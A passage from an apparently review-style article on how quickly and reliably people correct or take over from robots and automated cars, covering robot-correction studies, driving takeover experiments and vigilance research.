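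People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot, and so to correct it later and miss more of its failures. With efficient paths, the average correction came 13.5 s into the movement for the competent robot and 14.3 s for the incompetent one. With legible paths, the times were 13.6 s and 14.8 s. The competent robot still had about 15% of its path to go when people stepped in, while the incompetent robot had less than 5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

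Wang and colleagues found no evidence that people corrected the robot earlier or more accurately when its path was legible. However, they had only ten people in each combination of conditions, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

The results on missed and needless corrections are harder to interpret. These are the published averages:

| | Succeeds in 25% of attempts | Succeeds in 75% of attempts |
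|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failures among all uncorrected attempts | 4.1% | 7.1% |

On these figures, people missed more of the incompetent robot's failures and gave the competent robot more needless corrections. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite in both cases.

The figures for missed failures are inconsistent. The incompetent robot was due to fail in 48 attempts and succeed in 16. If supervisors missed 11.3% of the failures, they left about 5 uncorrected, along with at most 16 successes. Failures should therefore make up about a quarter of the uncorrected attempts, but the published figure is 4.1%.

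The numbers would fit if the paper had swapped the labels of the two rates. If people missed 4.1% of 48 failures, then about 2 of the 18 uncorrected attempts failed, which is 11%. The figures for the competent robot would also roughly agree. People would then have missed 7.1% of the competent robot's failures and 4.1% of the incompetent robot's, which is the pattern Wang and colleagues originally predicted. Confirming the swap would require recalculating the rates from the raw data. The results on needless corrections and timing do not depend on which labels are right.

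On either reading, the competent robot left fewer uncorrected failures in total. The published rates give about 0.5 missed failures per person with the competent robot and 5.4 with the incompetent one, or 1.1 and 2.0 if the labels are swapped. Even if people did become less watchful with the competent robot, it made so many fewer errors that they still missed fewer. The session lasted about an hour, and even the competent robot was due to fail every fourth attempt, so the experiment does not test supervision of a robot that rarely fails.

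The same laboratory later analysed a larger set of 3,585 corrections by 120 people on the same task, probably including those from the first study (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*). Many people waited until the robot had almost finished. The earliest corrections made up only 6.5% of the data, too few to analyse separately.

They trained a model to predict the moment of correction from seven features of the robot's movement, including its direction, its efficiency and its distance from the goal. This model predicted corrections better than one that used efficiency alone. For most groups of corrections, leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions. People may therefore pay more attention to whether the arm is heading the right way than to how far it still has to go.

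The task could explain some of the late corrections. A shape heading for a spot just beside the correct hole looks fine until the last moment. Neither study records when each error first became visible, so a late correction could be a slow response to an early sign or a fast response to a late one. The 13 to 15 s are measured from when the arm started moving, so they are not takeover delays.

### Waiting for the robot to recover

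The Q-OIL study found that people tend to take over when progress stalls. Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested how well this pattern predicts interventions in data they had not used to fit their model. The rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of the interventions, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A rule based on the quality of the robot's current action did worse, with 45% and 11%. Random guessing at the rate people intervened scored 8% on both measures.

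Stalled progress is therefore the best of these predictors, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If their instructions used similar words, the instructions may have caused part of the pattern.

In 30% of the takeovers, the robot was further from success at the end than at the beginning. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that the route to the goal after each human action was on average 3.2 times as long as the best available route during takeovers, and 1.9 times as long in ordinary demonstrations. A person who takes over starts from a situation they did not create and may need time to find a way out.

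Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied how experience affects the decision to wait. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. Each tunnel included a planned failure, such as the robot getting stuck at a dead end. The researchers measured each intervention against a reference point 10 s after the robot got stuck, which already allowed for some waiting.

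The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the 5 experts. Novices tended to react to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still beside a wall, while more experienced people gave the robot time to free itself. One intermediate participant let the robot sit against a wall for 10 to 20 s before stepping in, because it "sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time".

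The participant had noticed the problem and chosen to wait, so quicker reflexes or a better button would have made little difference to this delay. Reach times for Collins's best and worst buttons differed by 0.06 s, less than 1% of a 10 s wait.

It is unclear whether waiting helped. After the experiment, Jiang and colleagues simulated what the robot would have done after each intervention. The robot explored more ground with help from experts or intermediates than on its own, while help from novices made no reliable difference. But the experts also placed better waypoints, which pointed the robot away from the trouble, and that could explain their advantage.

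In one tunnel, the robot chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed this silent failure, in which the robot neither got stuck nor paused. The robot did better alone in that tunnel than with human help.

The timing varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 107 s in the published analysis after adjusting for the tunnel and the participant's experience. Some of this variation probably arose because people reacted to earlier hold-ups instead of the planned failure. The analysis treats each person's four runs as independent, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The expert group also had only five members.

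The two lines of research seem to conflict, since people corrected a competent arm sooner, but those who knew robots well gave the tunnel robot more time. The difference may be due to whether the robot could recover. The arm never corrected its own mistakes, so waiting could only make the person more certain that it was failing. The tunnel robot sometimes freed itself, so a person who knew this had a reason to wait.

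### A model of the decision to intervene

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat an intervention as a choice between the person's own action and the one they expect from the robot. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, meaning how well things are likely to turn out afterwards. If the person's preferred action is h, the probability that they intervene is

Φ(Q(s, h) − expected Q of the robot's action − c),

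where c is the effort of intervening. The formula uses the expected value of the robot's action because the person must decide before seeing what the robot does. They rely on a mental model of it, which may be wrong.

Suppose the person's action is better than the robot's expected action by 2 units. If the effort counts for 1 unit against intervening, they intervene with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If it counts for 3 units, the probability falls to 16%. People are also more likely to intervene when the robot's mistake would do more damage. In an example from Korkmaz and Bıyık, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop, and people are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic.

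In a test of the model, ten people supervised a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole in a box. The model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that the person would do nothing. Participants controlled the robot about 30 to 40% of the time, so the experiment did not test rare interventions.

The model uses only the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it does not capture people who wait for a recoverable failure before taking control. This gap seems serious, because in the other studies both stalled progress and the earlier path helped predict when people would act.

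A simple extension shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose the robot will recover by itself in the next few seconds with probability p. If it does, the person saves the effort c. If it doesn't, the delay adds a loss d. Waiting is better on average when

p · c > (1 − p) · d.

If the robot is as likely to recover as not, the person should wait when d is smaller than c. For a robot stuck in a tunnel, d is a few seconds of lost exploration, so waiting is sensible. For an arm about to knock a glass off a table, d is the loss of the glass, so the person should act unless recovery is almost certain.

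The loss d can also rise suddenly near the point of no return. A supervisor who misjudges where that point lies may keep waiting after the loss has risen. Experience could make this more likely if most errors the supervisor has seen were harmless and the robot usually recovered.

### Fractions of a second and many seconds

The reported times also differ because the clocks started and stopped at different events.

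| Study | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | the hand leaves the touch pad | the person presses the button | 0.11–0.17 s |
| Helander and colleagues | the arm passes its target | the person presses the button | 0.25–0.40 s |
| Sugimoto and colleagues | the arm moves the wrong way | the person stops the arm | 0.53 s |
| Wang and colleagues | the arm sets off | the person pushes the arm | 13.5–14.8 s |
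| Jiang and colleagues, one participant | the robot gets stuck | the person intervenes | 10–20 s |

Only the experiments by Helander's and Sugimoto's groups come close to measuring the whole delay from a visible error to a response, and in both the response was a stop. None of these studies measures the time from the first visible sign of a learner's error to the point when a person has gained control and is steering.

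The people in the stopping experiments were also primed, since they knew what an error would look like and, at least in the two American experiments, had practised the response. Errors were common. In the pilot by Helander and colleagues, the arm overran its target on at least one movement in ten. Collins told participants that the robot was newly installed and prone to malfunctions, and had each of them practise 20 emergency stops. In signal detection terms, such priming encourages a low criterion, so that people respond to slight evidence of danger. Participants also faced no penalty for stopping the robot by mistake.

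A person supervising a learning robot has fewer clear signs of trouble to react to, because the robot's normal behaviour varies and many odd movements turn out well. Even a motionless robot can be hard to interpret. Helander and Karwan cite a list by Sugimoto and Kawaguchi of five reasons why an industrial robot might stand still, from a planned pause to a breakdown, which operators found hard to tell apart. Someone who sees a learning robot stop has to consider that it may be about to try again.

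The errors in the recent studies were harmless, which probably encouraged participants to wait before stepping in. Two studies used simulated robots. In the shape-sorting experiment, the worst outcome for the participant was a misplaced block and, as far as they knew, a smaller bonus. An experimenter sat behind a curtain with an emergency stop. None of these experiments shows how much sooner people would step in if the robot could injure someone.

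Even the short times leave little margin for a moving vehicle. In the earlier example of a car drifting off course at 15 degrees, the supervisor had 0.94 s to take over. If a supervisor's delays followed the lognormal curve fitted to Sugimoto's results, about one in eight would exceed 0.94 s. Sugimoto's subjects were expecting to stop a robot, and according to the fuller account, they only had to let go of a button.

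## Takeover experiments in automated driving

Experiments with automated cars resemble human-gated training more closely than the stop-button experiments do, because the driver has to take control and steer. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the automation steers and controls the speed. The car then meets something it cannot handle, such as two crashed vehicles blocking its lane. In most experiments, an alarm (the takeover request) signals the driver to take over. In a silent failure, the driver gets no warning. A computer records how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button.

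The time budget runs from the request, or from the start of a silent failure, to the moment when the car would hit the obstacle or reach some other limit. The time available is shorter because it ends at the point of no return. A common budget is 7 s, often at 120 km/h. A car braking at 8 m/s² from that speed needs 69 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 s without braking. A driver who can only brake therefore has 4.9 s to begin.

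The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation by how much the driver still has to do. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in unprompted. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. A supervisor under human gating, like a Level 2 driver, has to watch and step in unprompted, but most takeover experiments concern Level 3.

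### Takeover times in 129 experiments

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Only five of the experiments used a real car. The averages ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s and a long tail of slow times. Their standard deviation of 1.45 s measures variation between experimental conditions, not between people within one condition.

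The shortest and longest takeover times came from very different tasks. In the fastest experiment, people braked as soon as a red stop sign appeared, taking 0.87 s on average. In the slowest, the car counted down for 60 s before the driver had to be in control.

Zhang and colleagues analysed these data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives the best evidence of causation. They correlated features of the experiments with takeover times across all 520 averages, which uses more data but may be confounded. They also fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of comparison and allowed each experiment its own baseline. The table gives the average differences within experiments and the differences the combined model predicts for an urgent Level 3 takeover with a baseline of 2.15 s.

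| Change | Within experiments | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| More time or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Having other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Hearing an alarm instead of only seeing one | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | not included |

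The combined model and the within-experiment comparisons differ most on handheld devices and alarms. Effects multiply in the combined model, so each changes the takeover time by fewer seconds when the takeover is urgent and the baseline time is short. The within-experiment figure for alarms also rests on five or fewer studies, and the model compares an audible alarm with any condition that lacked one, including those with no takeover request. Urgency has the largest effect in the combined model, while the time budget, handheld devices and alarms have about equal effects within experiments.

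When researchers compared drivers with and without a takeover request within the same experiment, the request made drivers 0.58 s faster. Across all the experiments, however, drivers who received a request were slower on average, at 2.75 s compared with 2.40 s for those who received none. This is probably because experiments without a request mostly used Level 2 automation, where drivers were already watching the road.

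Across 397 conditions, those with a longer average takeover time also tended to have a larger spread between drivers (correlation 0.82). A distraction that slows the average driver therefore tends to delay the slowest drivers even more, and both effects increase the share of takeovers that come too late.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) lists means and standard deviations of takeover times for 28 conditions from three experiments. If the times in each condition are lognormal, their log standard deviations range from 0.26 to 0.56, so the value of 0.5 assumed earlier for lognormal delays is realistic but towards the high end.

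Zhang and colleagues point out that the published average takeover times leave out drivers who never responded, since those drivers have no takeover time. They conclude that their analysis cannot show which time budget is safe, because crashes depend on the extreme cases.

### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

Drivers generally take longer to take over when they have more time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 s produced average takeover times of 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 s. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing drivers' ability to respond from their motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors, assesses the situation and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel. Zhang and colleagues suspect that motivation also explains why they found no consistent effect of age, even though reactions slow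 as people get older.

An average takeover time therefore partly reflects the experiment's time budget. Subtracting 2.72 s from a different budget does not give a safety margin, because people would probably have responded faster or slower under that budget.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time is enough for a takeover. The researchers whose experiments they tabulate recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 s. In ten of these experiments, the takeover took 2.65 s on average, and the recommended budget exceeded that time by a mean of 6.0 s. Liang and colleagues infer that a good buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

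That inference depends on which budgets the researchers tested. Nine of the tabulated experiments compared several budgets, and in six of them the recommended budget was the longest tested, so even longer budgets might have done better. The recommendations are also based on different standards, from collision rates to the comfort of elderly drivers.

Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows and then declining. When the budget is short, drivers swerve or brake too hard. When it is very long, they may take the request for a false alarm, and the handover becomes inefficient and annoying. Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high even then, so most of the decline is in comfort and efficiency. The curve is a hypothesis they have not quantified, but they describe the experiments needed to measure it.

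### Touching the wheel and regaining control

Studies usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first action, when much of the takeover remains. In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues divide a takeover into three stages. The driver notices the request and looks at the road, then decides on a manoeuvre and begins it, and finally carries it out. Of the 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers they reviewed, 30 measured the time until the driver switched the automation off, 25 measured the time until the first manoeuvre, and only three measured the time until a lane change was complete.

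Researchers don't agree on what counts as the start of a manoeuvre. Some stopped timing when the steering wheel had turned 0.25°, others at 10°. The most common threshold is 2° of steering or a brake pedal pressed 10% of the way down. A driver who nudges the wheel and then hesitates will have a much shorter measured reaction time with a 0.25° threshold than with a 10° one.

Researchers judge how well the driver took over by measures such as the shortest time to collision, the hardest braking and how much the car wanders in its lane. Drivers who react quickly can still do poorly on these measures, since a short takeover time can be a sign that the driver was in trouble. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

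*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports reaction time and takeover control time separately for 30 drivers taking over in 18 simulated situations, which differed in visibility, the gap to the car ahead and that car's acceleration. The average reaction time was 3.12 s, and none of the three factors changed it significantly. But the gap and the other car's acceleration did change the takeover control time.

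In supervised robot learning, the learner's training data begin with the supervisor's early, unsettled actions after taking over. In the Q-OIL study, 30% of takeovers left the robot further from success than before. Measuring the delay only up to the first touch of the controls would count all of those takeovers as prompt rescues.

### Failures without a request

Some production cars request a takeover so late that a driver who waited for the warning would almost always respond too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two cars warned the driver an average of 0.56 s and 0.47 s before they left the lane. Both times are shorter than the shortest of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected.

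Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, recorded two production cars drifting into the oncoming lane in tight curves and programmed a simulator to do the same. The real cars displayed their warning only after crossing the centre line. None of the 32 drivers in the simulator kept the car in its lane, as even the quick ones needed more time than they had. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 s, partly because they had to put their hands back on the wheel.

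In another test by Paula and colleagues, the car braked for no reason, and the driver had to override it by pressing the accelerator, the opposite of what people normally do in an emergency. Twenty-five of the 32 drivers failed to do so, although half the group had read a description of the system beforehand, worded like a real car manual.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied more closely how the delay depends on the failure. In each 15 s trial, a simulated car followed a bend until, at an unpredictable moment, a constant steering error made it drift towards the edge of the road. The drivers' only task was to keep the car on the road, and they took control by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. Some errors would have taken the car off the road within a few seconds, while others were almost too small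 to matter.

Let F be the time from the start of the error until the car would leave the road if nobody intervened. The published results imply an average reaction time of

0.64 · F − 0.33 seconds.

When an error left 3 s to respond, the drivers took 1.6 s and had 1.4 s to spare. When it left 6 s, they took 3.5 s and had 2.5 s to spare. Each extra second of warning added only 0.36 s of margin. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up the visible error over time and act when the total is large enough. This resembles the threshold model that Zhu and colleagues use for robot supervisors, and in driving it has experimental support.

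The earlier calculation, in which varying the time available doubled the share of late takeovers, assumed that delay and time available were independent. Mole's drivers reacted fastest to the most severe errors, which left them the least time, so for errors of this kind the share of late takeovers should rise by less.

Differences between the same driver's trials accounted for about 61% of the spread in the remaining margin, and differences between drivers for about 35%. Choosing the quickest people as supervisors would therefore remove less than half of the spread. Mole and colleagues warn that their sample was small, so the exact shares are uncertain.

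In some trials, the drivers also had to listen for target letters. This cut the remaining margin by only about 0.1 s, but the drivers steered about 12% less than they did without this task at the same margin. The first steering correction peaked 0.64 s after the takeover on average, which adds to the time before the car is back under control. When drivers had nothing else to do, they always took over before the car reached the edge of the road. Across all trials, including those with the listening task, the car left the road nine times (0.25% of trials).

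In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) used situations that might turn out to be harmless, which are harder to interpret than a steering error in an empty bend. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated town, sometimes steering themselves and sometimes supervising a car that kept its lane and speed. The experimenters told them that the automation could not respond to hazards. About once a minute, a pedestrian approached the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across their path. Half of these events never became dangerous.

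Under automation, the drivers mostly looked at the hazards just as early, but they acted later. When a pedestrian stepped out from the left, drivers who were steering responded 0.58 s before the event became dangerous, and those who were supervising responded 0.39 s after. For the other two hazards, supervising delayed the response by 0.64 s and 1.05 s. Drivers were also less likely under automation to react to pedestrians who then stopped at the kerb.

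The extra delay of up to a second therefore arose after they had seen the hazard. A person who is already driving can easily ease off the accelerator, while a supervisor has to switch the automation off. This fits the model by Korkmaz and Bıyık, in which the effort of intervening is a reason not to intervene. Lee and colleagues discarded trials with no recorded reaction, so their times may omit some cases in which the person never responded.

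### Watching the hazard and hitting it

A supervisor can also see the danger and still not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) describe three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 people supervised a real Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat secretly simulated the automation. The car ahead then swerved out of the lane to reveal an inflatable car or a garbage bag, and the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it.

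The experimenters had told all of them about the system's limits, including its inability to deal with objects in the lane, and reminded them during the drive to watch the road. The reminders kept their eyes on the road but did not prevent the crashes.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, timed each response from the videos. The object first came into view 11 s before the car would reach it. The car ahead hid it again at about 8 s and moved out of the way at about 3 s. By about 7.5 s, half the drivers had shown some sign of surprise, such as stretching to see better. The typical driver started to steer only in the last 2 s.

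Of the 21 drivers who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. A car slowing from 70 km/h at 8 m/s² has to start braking 1.2 s before it would reach the object. The drivers therefore had nearly 2 s to start braking after the car ahead pulled out, and they had a glimpse of the object well before that. In interviews after the drive, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act.

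The drivers who crashed had finished the perception stage of the takeover delay but were still deciding, so faster reflexes would not have helped. Helander and colleagues treated wrongly judging that there is no danger as a separate kind of failure, and these crashes seem to be real examples of it.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference to whether they crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not. Crashing was much more closely related to reported trust. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the automation would handle the object, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. But Pipkorn and colleagues asked about trust after the event, so crashing may have influenced the answers.

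This appears to conflict with the shape-sorting experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which people corrected a competent robot arm sooner than an incompetent one. But even the competent arm was set to fail on every fourth attempt, whereas the Volvo had driven faultlessly for half an hour, which gave people much stronger reason to assume it would cope.

### From cars to learning robots

A robot supervisor has some advantages over the average driver in these experiments, mainly that the supervisor expects errors. According to a German review of 160 sources on manual driving that Paula and colleagues summarise, people brake after about 0.7 s when they expect to have to, and after 1.0 to 1.5 s when an event surprises them. Practice also seems to help, since the second takeover in an experiment was a full second faster than the first, and a robot supervisor may take over dozens of times a day.

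Knowing what kind of error to expect helps too. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 drivers to recognise the situations in which the automation would predictably fail. The drivers put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner at these failures than at unpredictable ones. A person supervising a robot can similarly learn where its policy tends to fail, but each round of retraining may change where those failures occur.

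After an error, people can also gradually stop expecting another. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that drivers' trust in a simulated Level 3 car dropped after a failure and then fully recovered. The drivers watched the road more closely once the failure began, and less closely again as soon as it ended. They were free to do other things, so a dedicated supervisor might stay alert for longer.

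Having no other task removes the delays that phones and screens cause, but the robot supervisor also gets no alarm. The combined model by Zhang and colleagues can put a rough figure on this mixture. For an urgent event at Level 2 with no request, no visual task, empty hands and no other traffic, its coefficients give an average of

exp(1.062 − 0.466) = 1.8 s.

The figure is 2.9 s if the event is not urgent. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a request, so the estimate relies heavily on the assumption that effects simply multiply.

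The drivers in Mole's experiment took 1.6 s to respond when an error left them 3 s, which is close to this. But the two sources imply very different shares of late responses. If delays are lognormal with a mean of 1.8 s and a log standard deviation of 0.5, 10% of them exceed 3 s. With the narrower spread that Mole and colleagues measured, well under 1% exceed it. Their drivers repeatedly faced the same simple kind of error and had nothing to interpret, so the wider spread is the safer assumption for a robot whose errors vary.

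The controls put a robot supervisor at a disadvantage compared with a driver. Everyone in the driving experiments already knew how to steer a car, yet most failed when the right response was an unusual one. The operator of the robot hand described earlier also has to match the hand's posture and wait through a 2 s blend. Adding the blend to the 1.8 s estimate puts full control almost 4 s after the first sign of an error, not counting the time to match the posture.

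Many robots move slowly enough to allow for that, but supervisors may lose some of the benefit of low speed by responding later. If they behave like Mole's drivers, slowing a robot so that they have 4 s instead of 2 s would lengthen their average delay by about 1.3 s, so the safety margin would grow by only 0.7 s.

The driving figures may not be realistic even for cars. Nearly all come from simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, whereas Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 s from takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. Drivers in real danger may act sooner, and so might someone standing next to a robot that could injure them.

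The experiment that best matches the supervisor's situation also changes as the learner improves. Early in training, errors are frequent and the supervisor is in much the same position as Mole's drivers, who met a failure every 15 s and let the car leave the road in 0.25% of trials. At that rate, an hour of continuous trials would contain 240 failures and 0.6 road departures. Late in training, the supervisor is more like the Volvo drivers, who met one hazard in half an hour and crashed in 28% of cases. Two such hazards an hour would lead to 0.55 crashes.

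Errors are 120 times rarer in the second case, but the harm per hour is almost the same. The tasks differed too much for this match to be more than a coincidence, and neither experiment tested how hours of watching affect a supervisor. But a rise in the share of late takeovers from 0.25% to 28% is enough to cancel a hundredfold reduction in the learner's error rate.

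## Experiments on attention during long supervision

The Volvo drivers met their one hazard after half an hour, but a person supervising a learning robot may have to watch for much longer. Psychologists have studied long watches since the Second World War, and they usually find that people detect fewer rare events as time passes, a decline they call the vigilance decrement. Separately, people want stronger evidence before they report an event they have learned is unlikely. Both effects could make a supervisor less reliable as the robot improves.

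### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, a pointer moved round a blank dial in small regular steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Participants had to respond to each double jump.

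Detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. The decline can therefore matter in training sessions much shorter than a day.

The double jump was over in an instant, so a brief lapse in attention was enough to miss it. A robot that drifts off course stays off course, so a supervisor who looks back two seconds later can still see the error. When errors develop slowly, some lapses that would cause a miss in the laboratory would instead delay the takeover.

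### Two ways to miss an error

Signal detection theory, which Helander and colleagues applied to the emergency stop, separates two reasons for a miss. The evidence that something is wrong varies among harmless movements and among errors, and the theory usually describes the two groups as normal curves of equal width. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the supervisor's cutoff for responding lies above the midpoint between the centres. Then

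share of errors caught = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of harmless movements that cause a false alarm = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

The table gives illustrative values for a supervisor at the start of a watch and for two ways those values might change during the watch.

| | d′ | c | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 2.5 | 0.25 | 16% | 7% |
| Sensitivity falls | 1.5 | 0.25 | 31% | 16% |
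| Criterion rises | 2.5 | 0.75 | 31% | 2% |

Misses nearly double both when a supervisor can no longer tell errors from harmless movements and when a supervisor has grown reluctant to respond. False alarms rise in the first case and fall in the second, so recording only misses isn't enough to distinguish them.

Reluctance may even be the right policy. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the rule for the best cutoff. The watcher should respond when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a real signal as from noise, where

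β = (probability of noise / probability of a signal) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss).

With normal curves, the best criterion is c = ln β / d′. Suppose that missing an error is 20 times as bad as a needless takeover, that correct decisions count as zero, and that d′ is 2.5. The ideal supervisor then misses 6% of errors when one movement in ten is an error (β = 0.45), and 27% when one in a hundred is (β = 4.95), even though d′ is the same.

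That still means about 3 missed errors in 1,000 movements instead of 6. Raising the weight of a miss to 200 times that of a needless takeover would bring the miss rate back to about 6% but cause more false alarms.

### Supervising automated cars

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked people to watch for road hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. Detection fell steeply and reactions slowed as the drive went on. Participants found the task demanding and stressful. Greenlee told the radio station KTTZ that detection had dropped by 10% to 40% across the group's studies, from a starting level of 80% or 90%.

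The group's follow-up tested 60 drivers. The simulated car drove itself through fog and, every 2 or 4 seconds, passed a car stopped at an intersection. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out 38 cm into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one. According to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), accuracy was at best close to 88% even in the first 10 minutes, and it fell by 7% to 21% over the 40 minutes. The clear drop came between the first and second 10-minute periods.

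Each stopped car was visible for only about a third of a second, and the driver had to judge 15 or 30 of them a minute. Few robot supervisors make snap judgements at that rate, so these miss rates are weak evidence about theirs.

Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, gave people more time. Their 117 participants watched a 45-minute video of an automated drive in which a car came the other way about every 2 seconds. Of 1,350 oncoming cars, 68 crossed the centre line, and participants had 5 seconds to press a key. The averages for each quarter of the hazards were:

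| Quarter | Hazards missed | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3% | 1.03 s |
| Second | 3.4% | 1.05 s |
| Third | 6.6% | 1.12 s |
| Fourth | 6.2% | 1.11 s |

Misses rose almost fivefold, while responses slowed by less than a tenth of a second. In the earlier example, the supervisor has a median delay of 1 s and errors leave 2 s. If that delay grows by the same proportion as these response times and the supervisor misses errors at these rates, the late share rises from 9.5% in the first quarter to 16.5% in the last, mostly because of missed errors.

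Participants varied widely around the average. The standard deviation of the detection rate rose from about 4 percentage points in the first quarter to 11 in the third, so some participants must have missed far more than 7% of the hazards.

Slower reflexes seem to contribute little to late takeovers. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, participants took a five-minute reaction test after supervising an automated car and after driving one. In the larger of two comparisons without music, their reaction times averaged 0.294 s after supervising and 0.273 s after driving. This difference of about 0.02 s is very small compared with delays of one or two seconds, although the test may not reflect reaction times in the middle of a dull drive.

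### Supervising several aircraft

In a longer simulation, 131 students each supervised four unmanned aircraft for two hours, checking the automation's advice on images the aircraft sent back. In one task they counted diamonds among other shapes, and in the harder one they distinguished enemy tanks from friendly ones. The advice was correct 86.7% of the time for half the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

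On the tank task with unreliable advice, accuracy held up fairly well for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. With reliable advice, the decline was smaller and shorter. The diamond task showed no comparable decline in the second hour. The students could see the aircraft nearing the end of their routes, which may explain the late recovery. If so, they could still do the task well but had been putting in less effort.

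Accuracy here is a joint score for the student and the automation, so these results don't establish that reliable automation protects people from the decrement. A student who approved everything would have been right 86.7% of the time with the reliable system and 60% with the other. The score doesn't show how many of the automation's mistakes the students caught, which is what matters in a takeover. Even the reliable system was wrong about once in every seven or eight images, so nobody had to stay alert for a rare failure.

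The students also relied less on the tank advice as time passed, though the researchers had expected tired people to rely on it more. They left more images unprocessed after the first 45 minutes. A tired supervisor may therefore neglect the machine without coming to trust it.

### When there is little to do

In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), thirty people each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, with only four targets to find. The mission required them to act less than 2% of the time. They had phones, magazines and internet access, and each shared the room with two other participants.

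Video recordings showed that participants gave the task their full attention 34% of the time, did something else while still watching for 22%, and were not watching at all for 44%. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. Participants also interacted with the system about six times as much as the mission required.

Inattention did not clearly hurt performance. People who paid more attention tended to do better at finding and destroying targets, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The targets stayed available for a long time, so a participant could look away for minutes and still find them. A supervisor with only 2 s to respond to a robot error could not look away for nearly as long. If such errors came at random and without warning, Hart's participants would have been looking away at the start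 of 44% of them.

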